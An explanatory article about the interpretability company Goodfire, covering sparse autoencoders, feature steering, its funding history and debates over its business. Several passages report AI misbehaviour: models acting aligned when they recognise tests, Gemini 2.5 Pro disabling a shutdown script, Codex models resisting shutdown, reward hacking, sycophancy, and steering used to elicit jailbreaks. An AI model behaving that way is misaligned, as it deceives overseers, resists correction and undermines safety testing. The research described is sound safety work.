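# Goodfire and the business of interpretability

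## What interpretability is and how Goodfire began

Goodfire is a San Francisco company that sells tools and research for understanding what happens inside neural networks, the programs behind chatbots, image generators and a growing number of scientific models. Eric Ho, Tom McGrath and Dan Balsam founded it in 2024. It works in mechanistic interpretability, a field in which researchers examine a neural network's internal parts, as well as its behaviour, to learn how it computes its outputs. Investors valued the company at $1.25 billion in February 2026. The Information reported in November 2026 that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had looked into buying it (*OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*).

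The largest AI developers have their own interpretability teams, so it is unclear whether an independent company can support itself through this work. That depends partly on what the methods can do.

### Why a trained network is hard to read

Programmers write the rules of ordinary software, and other programmers can look them up, but nobody writes the rules of a neural network. Its developers choose a structure, made of layers of simple units connected by adjustable numbers (the parameters, or weights), and then run a training procedure. During training, a language model predicts the next word in a passage, and the procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct word more likely. After a vast number of repetitions the model predicts well, but nobody has decided what any particular weight should represent.

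Anyone who holds a neural network's weights can read every number in it. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, Ho contrasts this with neuroscience, where researchers struggle to get any signal from a single cell. Outsiders have the same access if the model is open-weight, meaning that its developer lets anyone download the parameters. The difficulty is that the numbers are unlabelled and there are so many of them. DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model that Goodfire has studied, has 671 billion parameters.

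As a model processes an input, each layer takes in a list of numbers, called an *activation*, and passes on another. A *neuron* is one of the units that produce an activation. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the total and outputs one number. A layer of 4,000 neurons therefore produces an activation of 4,000 numbers, which one can picture as an arrow in a 4,000-dimensional space. A *feature* is a pattern in the activations that corresponds to something a person can name, such as a topic or a tone. Researchers usually treat a feature as a direction in that space. The further the arrow extends in that direction, the more strongly the topic or tone is present.

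Reading a network would be easy if each neuron carried one feature. Some neurons in early image models seemed to work that way, and researchers could trace how detectors for car windows, car bodies and wheels fed a detector for whole cars, an arrangement they called a circuit. Many other neurons looked polysemantic, meaning they responded to several unrelated things. The best-known example fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Language models looked harder to read. Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* describes two results from 2023. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, rated the interpretability of neurons in a small language model on a scale that ran to 14, and the median neuron scored 0. A project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

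The leading explanation was *superposition*. A space of 4,000 dimensions has room for only 4,000 directions at exact right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. A network that has to represent more concepts than it has neurons can give each concept one of these nearly perpendicular directions. The concepts then interfere slightly, which does little harm as long as only a few are present at a time. But the network becomes harder for people to interpret, because each neuron helps represent many concepts and means little by itself.

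### The sparse autoencoder

If features are directions, and the directions do not line up with neurons, someone has to find them. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features drawn from a large dictionary. It has two steps. Call the activation x, a list of n numbers. The encoder turns it into a list f of m feature strengths, where m is usually much larger than n:

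f = ReLU(E x + b)

E is a table of learned weights, b is a list of learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative result with zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original activation from the feature strengths alone:

x̂ = D f + c

Each column of D is the direction that belongs to one feature, and c is another learned offset. Training adjusts all four sets of numbers to make this loss as small as possible, averaged over a very large number of activations:

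loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activation and the rebuilt one. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, the total strength of the active features multiplied by λ, a weight that the researcher sets. Researchers usually hold the columns of D at length one, since otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking f and enlarging D, without making f any sparser.

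A toy case shows the penalty at work. Suppose that a layer has two neurons and that an SAE has learned three features: "legal language" with direction (0.6, 0.8), "French" with direction (0.8, −0.6) and "sarcasm" with direction (−1, 0). The encoder uses the same three directions with an offset of −0.1 each, c is zero and λ is 0.2. A French contract produces the activation (2.6, 1.8). The encoder computes:

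- legal language: 0.6 × 2.6 + 0.8 × 1.8 − 0.1 = 2.9
- French: 0.8 × 2.6 − 0.6 × 1.8 − 0.1 = 0.9
- sarcasm: −1 × 2.6 − 0.1 = −2.7, which ReLU turns into 0

The two original numbers, which meant nothing separately, have become 2.9 for legal language and 0.9 for French. From these, the decoder computes 2.9 × (0.6, 0.8) + 0.9 × (0.8, −0.6) = (2.46, 1.78), which is close to the original. The squared error is 0.02 and the penalty is 0.2 × 3.8 = 0.76, so the loss is 0.78.

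Strengths of 3.0 and 1.0 would rebuild the activation perfectly, but they would raise the penalty to 0.80, so the SAE gets a lower loss by slightly understating both features. Strengths of 3.6 for legal language, 1.8 for French and 1.0 for sarcasm would also rebuild it perfectly, but the contract contains no sarcasm, and the loss would be 1.28. Without the penalty, training would not favor either exact answer over the other.

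In practice the dictionaries are much bigger. The one behind Paint with Ember, an image tool that Goodfire released in 2025, held 10,240 features, according to a company profile by Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture investor. The tool used a variant called BatchTopK, which drops the penalty and keeps only the strongest features across a batch of inputs, setting the rest to zero.

An SAE's features are directions identified only by number, so someone has to look at the inputs that activate each one and guess what those inputs have in common. With thousands of features to label, researchers use a language model for this, a practice known as auto-interpretability. Each label is a hypothesis, and it can be wrong even when the SAE reconstructs the model's activations well.

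Once engineers have labelled a direction, they can also use it for feature steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by raising or lowering a feature in its activations while it runs. Adding 2 units of "French" to the activation above would change it from (2.6, 1.8) to (4.2, 0.6), and the later layers would use the new values.

A *probe* is a simpler tool, a small classifier trained on activations to detect a single property, such as whether the text contains private data. The most common kind multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. Training a probe requires labelled examples, whereas an SAE needs no labels and can find features that nobody thought to look for. However, an SAE may lack a clean feature for the property a customer cares about.

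Ho told Sequoia Capital that SAEs give a partial map, that the concepts are not totally clean, and that SAEs do not yet allow precise edits without side effects. The model under study also stays as tangled as before, since only the second network is tidy.

Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, has since argued in an essay that he and others misread the canonical evidence for superposition. He retrained InceptionV1, the image model behind the early examples, at the same size and on the same data but with ordinary architectural improvements, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. From a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, he estimates that roughly 90% of neurons have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. He attributes much of the remaining mixture to neurons that grow by association;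 one that detected the letters "iy", for example, came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". If he is right, researchers can study networks directly and need SAEs much less.

He calls this a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on the threshold for what counts as one job. An October 2026 article on newsroomamerica.com, summarising reporting by MIT Technology Review, includes some objections. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a research non-profit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's can both be roughly true, because researchers could know what most neurons respond to without knowing how billions of weights combine them into an answer. Ho told Sequoia Capital that the field would "figure it all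 out" in 2028.

### The founders and the problem they chose

SAEs were fairly new when Goodfire started. In 2023, Anthropic showed that SAEs could extract readable features from a small language model. In May 2024, it showed that they also worked on one of its commercial models, which meant a company could try to sell the technique.

Ho and Balsam both worked at RippleMatch, a recruiting software company, until 2023. Ho founded it in 2016 to match students with employers, after a frustrating job search in his last year at Yale. Menlo Ventures' *Leading Goodfire’s $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think* (2025) credits him with raising its annual recurring revenue above $10 million. Work-Bench, which backed both RippleMatch and Goodfire, lists him as RippleMatch's chief technology officer, while Contrary Research lists him as its chief executive. Balsam was RippleMatch's founding engineer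 and later, according to South Park Commons' *Goodfire*, its head of AI. While adding AI to the company's products, he found that he could not engineer properly with a component whose workings he could not see.

McGrath brought the research background. By his own account in *Thomas McGrath*, a profile for the research training programme MATS, he worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, from 2019 to late 2023, studying the interpretability of language models and of the chess program AlphaZero, and was a founder of the laboratory's interpretability team. He co-wrote a paper on extracting chess concepts from AlphaZero that were new to human players and teaching them to a grandmaster, an early sign that a network's internals might hold commercially valuable knowledge. Contrary Research dates his departure from Google to March 2024, when he joined South Park Commons, a community for people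 deciding what to build next. There or shortly before, he had written a document that matched much of what Ho and Balsam believed, and the three joined forces.

Contrary Research dates Goodfire's founding to June 2024. Goodfire's own posts don't give a month but are consistent with that date. Deng (2024), in *Goodfire raises $7M seed*, announced the first funding on 15 August 2024, and *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, published on 17 April 2025, places the founding less than a year earlier, which together put it between mid-April and mid-August 2024. Deng lists Ho as chief executive, McGrath as chief scientist and Balsam as chief technology officer, as does *Goodfire*, a page by the seed investor Lightspeed. For some months the company worked from a windowless room at South Park Commons, according to its February 2026 funding announcement, *Understanding,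 Learning From, and Designing AI*.

The problem they set out to solve had a commercial side and a safety side. Deng argued that developers could not debug models they could not see into, which left them with costly retraining or trial and error with prompts. The post cites a McKinsey survey in which 44% of business leaders reported at least one bad consequence from unintended model behaviour. This is evidence of demand for reliable models, but it doesn't show whether looking inside a model is the best way to make it reliable. The company also said it aimed to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. Ho had connected the commercial and safety goals before Goodfire existed. In a December 2023 post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, he argued that for-profit companies could grow faster than non-profits, and that startups working on short-term safety problems would end up well placed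 to tackle long-term ones.

### A public benefit corporation

Goodfire's legal form, the public benefit corporation, follows that reasoning. This is a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit that it will pursue alongside profit. State law sets the terms, and Delaware's version, which most venture-backed public benefit corporations use, requires directors to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the benefit named in the charter. The company must also report to its stockholders on that benefit at least every two years.

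Delaware places light duties on public benefit corporations. It does not require the company to publish the report or have an outsider check it. It sets no cap on profits or dividends, grants no tax exemption and does not forbid a sale. If directors neglect the public benefit, members of the public cannot sue, and stockholders generally need at least 2% of the shares to do so. In practice, the form protects directors who give up some profit for the mission but does little to compel them to. Goodfire's *About Us* describes the company as a public benefit corporation headquartered in San Francisco but does not name its state of incorporation, and other states' rules differ in detail. Goodfire still described itself as a public benefit corporation in its February 2026 press release, carried by Venture Capital Access Online.

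### The early researchers

Goodfire recruited from the small group that had built the field. The August 2024 announcement quotes Nick Cammarata as an outside admirer, and by April 2025 Menlo Ventures described him as part of the team. At OpenAI he had worked with Chris Olah, later a co-founder of Anthropic, on the studies that introduced features and circuits as the units of analysis. He also started the OpenAI project that used language models to explain neurons, which was the origin of auto-interpretability.

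Lee Sharkey, who had also joined the team by that date, did early work on SAEs for language models. Ho credits that work to Sharkey's group at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation he co-founded, but MATS's *Lee Sharkey* places it at Conjecture, his earlier employer. Sharkey was still at Apollo when he, Chughtai and colleagues published *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey with co-authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities. At Goodfire he has moved away from SAEs, and his group works on parameter decomposition, which tries to split a network's weights, rather than its activations, into understandable parts.

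Owen Lewis came from Google, where he had worked on coding agents, and Leon Bergen is on leave from a professorship at the University of California, San Diego. Both co-wrote Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), a study of models that cheat on their tasks, with Atticus Geiger, who also co-wrote the 2025 survey with Sharkey.

### Timeline, 2024 to 2026

Most of the dates below come from Goodfire's list of company posts and its funding announcements. The entry for 16 November 2026 is based on OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes a pilot where outside groups evaluate OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company.

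| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Ho, McGrath and Balsam found Goodfire | Contrary Research |
| 15 August 2024 | Goodfire announces a $7 million seed round | Deng |
| December 2024 | It launches Ember, its first commercial platform, which gives programmable access to the features of open-weight models | Contrary Research |
| 10 January 2025 | It releases SAEs for two of Meta's Llama models | Goodfire |
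| 20 February 2025 | It publishes its work on Evo 2, the Arc Institute's DNA model | Goodfire |
| 17 April 2025 | It announces a $50 million Series A, with Anthropic among the investors | Goodfire |
| 30 July 2025 | It announces a partnership with Radical AI in materials science | Goodfire |
| 5 February 2026 | It announces a $150 million Series B at a $1.25 billion valuation | Goodfire |
| April 2026 | It opens Silico, a platform on which an AI agent runs interpretability experiments, to early users | |
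| 17 September 2026 | It publishes its study of probes that detect cheating by models | Goodfire |
| October 2026 | Cammarata publishes his essay against superposition | Cammarata |
| 16 November 2026 | OpenAI names Goodfire as one of four embedded assessors | OpenAI |
| November 2026 | News breaks that OpenAI explored buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion | The Information |

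## Three views on whether interpretability can be a business of its own

People who work in interpretability or invest in it disagree about whether a company can support itself by selling it. Goodfire and its investors expect a large market for an independent supplier (the independent-supplier view). Others think the work is valuable but belongs inside the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general models (the in-house view). More sceptical researchers doubt that looking inside a model beats cheaper methods often enough to support a product (the cheaper-methods view).

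Investors have published the full argument for the independent-supplier view. The arguments for the other two are pieced together from an analyst's list of risks and researchers' comments on their own work, so parts of both are inference.

### The independent-supplier view

Goodfire's founders and three of its investors, Menlo Ventures, DFJ Growth and B Capital, make a case with five premises:

1. Companies are moving neural networks into work where mistakes are costly. Deedy Das of Menlo Ventures expects models to be everywhere, and doubts that people will be comfortable "letting black boxes govern our lives".
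2. Testing a model from the outside misses failures, and adjusting it from the outside can cause new ones.
3. Engineers who can look inside a model can find the cause of a failure and fix it. In *Goodfire: Interpreting the AI Black Box*, Glein, Tu and Sirenko of DFJ Growth call this AI's "read/write" moment. They compare it to the arrival of DNA sequencing and gene editing in biology, and of debuggers, compilers and version control in software.
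4. Everyone who trains or adapts a model therefore needs such tools. Yan-David Erlich of B Capital was previously an executive at Weights & Biases, which sells software for tracking machine-learning experiments. In Venture Capital Access Online's *AI Lab Goodfire Raises $150M at $1.25B Valuation* (2026), he recalls watching thousands of teams there who could monitor their models but not understand why they behaved as they did.
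5. One supplier can serve all of these teams, because the methods carry over between kinds of model. Ho told Sequoia Capital that Goodfire works on genomics, image, video and language models, and that what it learns from one helps with the others.

The second premise has the best evidence. Ho's example is emergent misalignment, a result from Owain Evans's research group. The group fine-tuned a model (trained it further) only on insecure code, and the model began praising dictators and talking of enslaving humanity. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* adds the April 2025 ChatGPT update, which made the chatbot extremely flattering to users. OpenAI had tested the update before release, but only users' reports revealed the problem.

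The usual methods failed in both cases, but neither case shows that interpretability would have done better, and by Ho's own account edits made with interpretability have side effects too. The usual methods also work well enough for some problems. Asked about propaganda in Chinese open-weight models, Ho told Sequoia Capital that developers can remove much of it fairly easily with additional training data.

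Ho's favourite analogy, the steam engine, has a similar weakness. Early engineers built steam engines without thermodynamics, and some blew up. The theory later made engines safer and much better, but as Ho acknowledged, the Industrial Revolution was already under way by then. If AI follows the same course, companies may profit for a long time from models they don't understand before they feel any need to pay for understanding.

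Erlich's experience is good evidence that many teams have the problem, but not that they would pay to solve it. Weights & Biases won customers across the industry as a neutral supplier of tools, which is what Goodfire hopes to do. CoreWeave, a cloud computing company, then bought Weights & Biases in March 2025, according to Contrary Research.

In its Series B announcement in early 2026, Goodfire said that it engaged "deeply and selectively" and was taking on a few design partners, meaning customers who help shape a product during development. Companies often start this way, but it is more like consulting than selling a debugger.

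The investors' essays are also advocacy by Goodfire shareholders, and some of the money was a bet on the founder. In *Announcing Our Investment in Goodfire*, Chesley (2025) calls Work-Bench's investment a case study in community and says the firm had known Ho for more than seven years.

### The in-house view

Sonya Huang, one of Ho's interviewers at Sequoia Capital, put this view to him as a question. Interpretability looked like core functionality for any company that builds foundation models, she said, so why have a standalone company? Aditya Mehta, who wrote the Contrary Research profile, lists in-house teams first among Goodfire's key risks, though he thinks the company could lead its market. Neither of them asserts the view outright. Its strongest form combines their points with what lab researchers report about their own advantages:

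1. The methods need a model's weights, and the leading labs keep theirs private. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* contains an example. After another research group, Palisade, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted being shut down, the DeepMind team could not properly investigate, because the models are closed.
2. The labs have the computing power and the training data. The DeepMind team counts both, along with access to frontier models, among the significant advantages of working where it does.
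3. The labs employ many of the researchers and can hire more. Mehta points out that large technology companies often take talent from AI startups, sometimes through deals that stop short of a formal acquisition.
4. The labs have strong reasons to build their own tools. Mehta cites a public commitment by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to invest significantly in detecting model problems reliably by 2027. Smaller companies, meanwhile, can use free tools from open-source groups such as EleutherAI.
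5. An outside firm can therefore study the most important models only by invitation, as a contractor. If its work becomes valuable enough, a lab will buy the firm or hire its staff.

The conclusion in the fifth premise is an inference, but events in late 2026 fit it. OpenAI brought Goodfire in to assess its models. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* describes talks over "a possible acquisition or partnership", in which Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took a particular interest in Cammarata's work. However, this evidence concerns only one lab, and the article describes talks rather than a sale.

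Ho replied to Huang that an independent company sees more of the field than a lab team, which mostly studies its employer's models, and that the field needs a third-party perspective. Supporters of in-house interpretability would find the second point hard to rebut. A lab can build excellent tools, but outsiders have less reason to trust its verdict on its own product, and if the lab bought the company that assessed its models, that company would no longer be independent.

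The premise about weights also applies to only part of the market. A hospital or biology institute that trains its own model can give anyone access to it, and anyone can study an open-weight model. Computing power is also less of an obstacle than it may seem. In February 2026, Goodfire published an account of collecting activations from a trillion-parameter model.

Investors could do well even if the in-house view is right. If a lab bought Goodfire for several billion dollars, Goodfire's shareholders would make a large profit, but the company would no longer be independent.

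### The cheaper-methods view

The most prominent researcher close to this view is Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which McGrath helped to found. A commenter on the team's post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, evidently Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, is more sceptical. The commenter recalls leaving interpretability out of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a 2021 research agenda whose lead author was Hendrycks, and calls the field's disappointments entirely foreseeable.

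Both criticise a research programme. Neither is assessing Goodfire as a business, so the last two premises here are an extension of what they say:

1. The test of a method is how well it performs a task, and a more detailed picture of the network is worth little unless it helps with one.
2. On most tasks, simple methods do as well as elaborate ones or better. The simple methods include writing a better prompt, reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers (its chain of thought) and training an ordinary probe.
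3. Complexity is expensive. Each extra layer brings more settings to tune, more code and more places for bugs, and the DeepMind team warns that if a method is too complicated, "no one will use it".
4. The simple methods are public, so a competent customer can apply them without a supplier.
5. The cases in which only a specialist's methods will do are too rare to support a company.

### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

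The main evidence for the cheaper-methods view is the DeepMind team's change of course, which it announced in early December 2025. The team had once aimed to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. Over the previous year it had moved to what it calls pragmatic interpretability, and it urged other researchers to do the same. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast, reports that Nanda considers the most ambitious vision of the field "probably dead".

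Under the new approach, researchers start from a goal that matters for the safe arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most kinds of work. They then choose a proxy task, a measurable stand-in for that goal that they can attempt on today's models. They try the simplest methods first and develop new ones only when those fail. Researchers may still follow their curiosity, but the team suggests doing so for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, then finding a task that confirms the insight or moving on.

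The team gives several reasons, including that models have become more interesting to study. Researchers had speculated for years about models that behave differently when they recognise a test, and in 2025 they could observe one.

Another is disappointment with ambitious work, including the team's own. SAEs leave a reconstruction error that shows no sign of going away. When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts often compensate, which makes the results harder to interpret. Models now also reason in long chains and use outside tools repeatedly, so explaining a single step covers little of what they do. Some researchers have tried to build networks that are interpretable from the start, but the team sees no sign that this will become cheap enough for frontier models.

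The team also concluded that it had been measuring the wrong thing. It spent much of 2024 improving SAEs on reconstruction error and sparsity, but could not tell how useful a given improvement was. It learned more from trying SAEs on practical tasks, where they mostly disappointed, and then gave them a lower priority.

Its leading example of the pragmatic approach comes from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its existing tests for misaligned behaviour and found that the rate had dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. A team of five led by Jack Lindsey used a single pair of contrasting prompts to derive a direction in the activations that corresponded to awareness of being tested, then subtracted it while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%, which made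 the tests informative again.

The direction might also contain concepts related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it could have caused the behaviour it seemed to uncover. The DeepMind team doubts this happened but says researchers must check for it. SAEs, which the field had worked on for years, did no better than this simple vector. Nanda (2025) draws the same lesson from the case in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

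In another example, the team didn't need access to the network's internals. It gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and told it that it would be shut down before it had finished them. The model had access to the shutdown script and sometimes disabled it, even after being told to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the chain of thought and found that the model was confused by two conflicting instructions, although its behaviour had looked like self-preservation. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown took absolute priority, Gemini complied every time.

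These cases support the claims that simple methods often suffice and that complexity has drawbacks, but they give much less support to the claim that reading internals is not worth paying for. Lindsey's team succeeded by editing activations. Ordinary alternatives would have been hard to make work, because a model that can recognise text written by another model will recognise most tests made with little effort as tests. Google DeepMind could not think of another method that it expected to work better. It also lists "cheap and effective monitors via probes" among interpretability researchers' strengths, and still rates SAEs as powerful for discovering what nobody thought to look for. It is sceptical of SAEs as classifiers, but Nguyen and colleagues found them better for detecting personal information, although they did worse on English-only data.

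The post is not about customers either, because its tasks are chosen for what they teach about future AI. The team distinguishes this approach from applied interpretability, which treats a present-day use, such as monitoring for misuse, as the goal in itself. A method could be useful to a customer, for example by saving a bank money, without meeting the team's standard, and meeting it doesn't guarantee buyers.

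The pragmatic turn does threaten what a specialist like Goodfire can charge for. If one pair of prompts can match years of work on SAEs, a customer with a capable engineer may not need a specialist. But this example arguably supports the in-house view more than the cheaper-methods view, since a handful of Anthropic employees did the work on an Anthropic model before its release.

Some researchers think the turn is a mistake. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that interpretability has overhead that black-box methods don't, yet must compete with them on results, so the work that survives is whatever scored well, whether or not it produced understanding. Another critic, in the discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, argues that nobody can plan the most important discoveries around their eventual use, and asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying. The DeepMind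 team accepts that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs and wants some of the field to pursue it, but thinks too many researchers already do.

The critics may well be right about science, but their argument helps a company less. A customer also has to pay the overhead, so it is fair to compare a product with cheaper methods. Goodfire's commitment to basic research, which it reaffirmed when it raised its Series B, therefore depends on investors who will wait for the results.

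### The five questions on which the views part

The disagreement comes down to five questions, each of which needs a fair comparison.

1. Does steering beat prompting? Anyone can write a prompt at almost no cost, so steering has to give control that instructions cannot, without making the model's other answers worse.
2. Is reading a model's internals cheaper than reading its outputs? A probe uses activations that the model has already computed, whereas an LLM judge, a second language model that reads and grades the text, has to run separately. The saving counts only if the probe is about as accurate.
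3. Does interpretability improve training? Goodfire reports that it halved a language model's hallucinations, its confident false statements. The comparison that matters is with ordinary training on the same budget, including any damage to the model's other abilities.
4. Does interpretability yield scientific discoveries worth paying for? A finding has to be new and hold up in the laboratory, and someone has to value it enough to pay for more. Researchers could also have found it by analysing the original data, without opening a model.
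5. Do the labs buy, build or absorb? They can pay an outside supplier, rely on their own teams, or acquire the supplier or its staff.

The holders of these views have stated only some of the predictions below. The rest follow from their premises.

| Question | Independent-supplier view | In-house view | Cheaper-methods view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does steering beat prompting? | Yes, where customers need precise control, and they will pay for it | Sometimes, but on closed models only the labs can do it | Seldom, apart from special cases such as models that recognise tests |
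| Is reading internals cheaper than reading outputs? | Yes, and companies buy their monitors from a specialist | Yes, and the labs build monitors for their own models | Often, but customers can train simple probes themselves |
| Does interpretability improve training? | Yes, with fewer side effects than ordinary fine-tuning, so it becomes a standard tool | Yes, but the labs gain most and keep their methods private | Little, compared with better data or ordinary fine-tuning |
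| Does it yield discoveries worth paying for? | Yes, and scientific customers come back for more | Perhaps; this is an outside firm's safest market, because the labs do not control most scientific models | Some discoveries, but few that cheaper analysis would have missed |
| Do the labs buy, build or absorb? | They buy tools and outside assessments while keeping their own teams | They build, hire outsiders for limited jobs and absorb the best of them | They build simple tools, and any acquisition is for the researchers |

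## Ember, open sparse autoencoders and the market for feature steering

Goodfire's first product line was feature steering, which it offered through Ember until early 2026. Outside researchers have since compared steering with prompting several times, so there is more independent evidence about this part of the business than about most others.

### From the research preview to Ember

In September 2024, Goodfire put a chat interface online where users could talk to Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, and change its features during the conversation. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* describes how the company trained an SAE on activations from the model's layer 19 and had Claude label the features. The company used text from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a million real conversations with chatbots, because features learned from ordinary web text carried over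 less well to chat. The interface estimated how much each feature had contributed to a given word in the model's reply and listed the top ones. Users could then turn any of these up or down, within the range Goodfire had recorded in its data.

Some features steered the model reliably, while others that looked very similar had little or no effect. Turning up one feature was usually enough to produce a behaviour, but suppressing a behaviour often meant turning down several. Goodfire suspected that the rest of the network was restoring what the user had removed. The difficulty of suppressing behaviour is a drawback in a commercial product, because companies probably want to stop unwanted behaviour at least as often as they want to add new behaviour.

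Before the release, Goodfire worked with Haize Labs, a company that tests AI models for weaknesses, on using steering for red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its faults. By pushing a model towards or away from particular features, testers can bring out jailbreaks, in which the model complies with requests it should refuse. McGrath presents the collaboration in *Our Approach to Safety at Goodfire* as a way to find vulnerabilities. This is a promising use for steering because testers who want to know what a model could do may not mind if steering makes its text a little worse. Attackers could use the same technique, so Goodfire filtered out many harmful features and offered safety researchers access on request.

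On 23 December 2024, Goodfire launched Ember, an API (a service that programmers call from their own software) that ran two Meta models, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. According to API Evangelist, a directory of such services, Ember accepted requests in OpenAI's format, so developers could connect existing applications without rewriting much. Goodfire named Rakuten, Apollo Research and Haize Labs as early partners. Rakuten is a Japanese internet company that later used Goodfire's probes. The other two work on AI safety and testing, so their partnerships are weak evidence of demand from ordinary businesses.

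Ember offered four main uses:

- Developers could search the features and see which were active in a piece of text.
- They could steer the model by setting features by hand. They could also describe a behaviour in a short prompt and let a function called Auto Steer choose the features and their strengths.
- They could build classifiers from features. Goodfire's example judged the sentiment of financial text with a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no tests, on three features: "partial ownership stakes", "gradual improvement" and "business expansion". It was right 75% of the time.
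- They could make a model resist jailbreaks by turning up its refusal feature whenever Ember detected a jailbreak pattern.

The jailbreak defence has the clearest advantage over a prompt, because a user can't talk a model out of a change to its activations as they might with written instructions. Goodfire tested the defence on prompts from StrongREJECT, a public set of harmful requests, and said that it made the model drastically more robust without affecting performance, speed or cost. The text of the announcement gives no figures for this. The performance claim is plausible for ordinary requests, because the steering starts only after the detector is triggered, but it depends on how often harmless requests trigger the detector by mistake.

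The classifier result is harder to judge. Goodfire suggested such classifiers might be faster and cheaper than prompting or fine-tuning, but gave no accuracy figure for either method on the same data.

At a 2025 conference, Mark Bissell of Goodfire showed Ember to software engineers as a form of "neural programming". He took a Llama model that had failed to keep information confidential, found a relevant feature and steered it. According to the summary by AI Engineer, the organiser, he hoped for something like the guarantees of conventional software, but the demonstration supported only the narrower claim that an engineer could inspect and change one particular failure.

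### One steering request, step by step

In McGrath, Balsam and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, Goodfire's researchers asked the model about the Andromeda Galaxy while turning up a feature for talking like a pirate. A request of this kind works as follows:

1. The developer finds the feature by its label. Its column in the SAE's decoder supplies a direction, d.
2. The developer chooses a strength, α.
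3. While the model runs, the software takes the activation at the SAE's layer, h, and adds the direction multiplied by the strength:

h' = h + αd

4. The later layers receive h' in place of h and use it to choose the next word.
5. The software repeats the addition for every further word of the reply.

Goodfire's software makes the change inside the SAE. It raises one feature's strength, decodes the result and adds back whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. The decoder only multiplies and adds, so the outcome matches the formula.

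Real activations in this model contain 8,192 numbers, but two are enough to show what α does. Suppose that the first number represents the astronomy in the conversation and the second represents pirate style. The activation is h = (3, 0) and the direction is d = (0, 1), so a strength of 4 gives h' = (3, 4). The model has written "The Andromeda Galaxy is about 2.5 million" and must choose between three next words. To keep the sum short, skip the later layers and suppose that the model scores each word directly from h':

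- "light-years" scores 2 × the first number
- "leagues" scores the first number + the second
- "arr" scores 2 × the second number − the first

A language model turns scores into probabilities by raising e, about 2.718, to the power of each score and dividing by the total. The results are:

| α | h' | Scores | "light-years" | "leagues" | "arr" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 0) | 6, 3, −3 | 95% | 5% | 0% |
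| 2 | (3, 2) | 6, 5, 1 | 73% | 27% | 0% |
| 4 | (3, 4) | 6, 7, 5 | 24% | 67% | 9% |
| 8 | (3, 8) | 6, 11, 13 | 0% | 12% | 88% |

At a strength of 2, the correct unit is still the most likely, but the style can already change where the facts matter less. If "Hello" scores 1 as the opening word and "Ahoy" scores α, which is 2 here, the model opens with "Ahoy" 73% of the time. At 4, the pirate direction starts to outweigh the astronomy, and the model will probably give the distance in leagues. At 8, it writes "arr". The software makes the same addition at each following word, so the model is likely to keep writing "arr".

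Another problem in real models is that adding one feature weakens the others. Llama rescales the activation to a standard size before each later layer uses it. The activation (3, 8) has a length of about 8.5, so after rescaling, astronomy has only about 35% of the strength it had before the user added pirate style.

Goodfire saw a similar progression, on its own scale of strength. At 0.4, the model used a little pirate speech, and at about 0.5 its style changed completely. At 0.6, most facts were still correct, but the galaxy's size was wrong. At 1, many facts were wrong, and the model had converted some quantities into nautical units such as knots. At 1.4, every factual claim was wrong. McGrath and colleagues did not know how steering damages factual recall, so the rescaling above is only one plausible contributor.

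Goodfire had asked Claude to rate each answer for coherence and pirate style but not for factual accuracy, so Claude still gave a high score at α = 1.4. A company that tunes α against such a judge could easily ship an assistant that writes coherently in the intended style but makes factual errors.

Steering worked differently on DeepSeek R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* reports that steering failed if it began at the start of the reasoning. The researchers had to wait until R1 had written an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". When they steered some features too strongly, R1 went back to its original behaviour, and it became incoherent only when they steered more strongly still. They suspect that the model in some sense detects its own confusion and corrects course. If other reasoning models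 do the same, steering will be harder to use on the kind of model that companies now want most.

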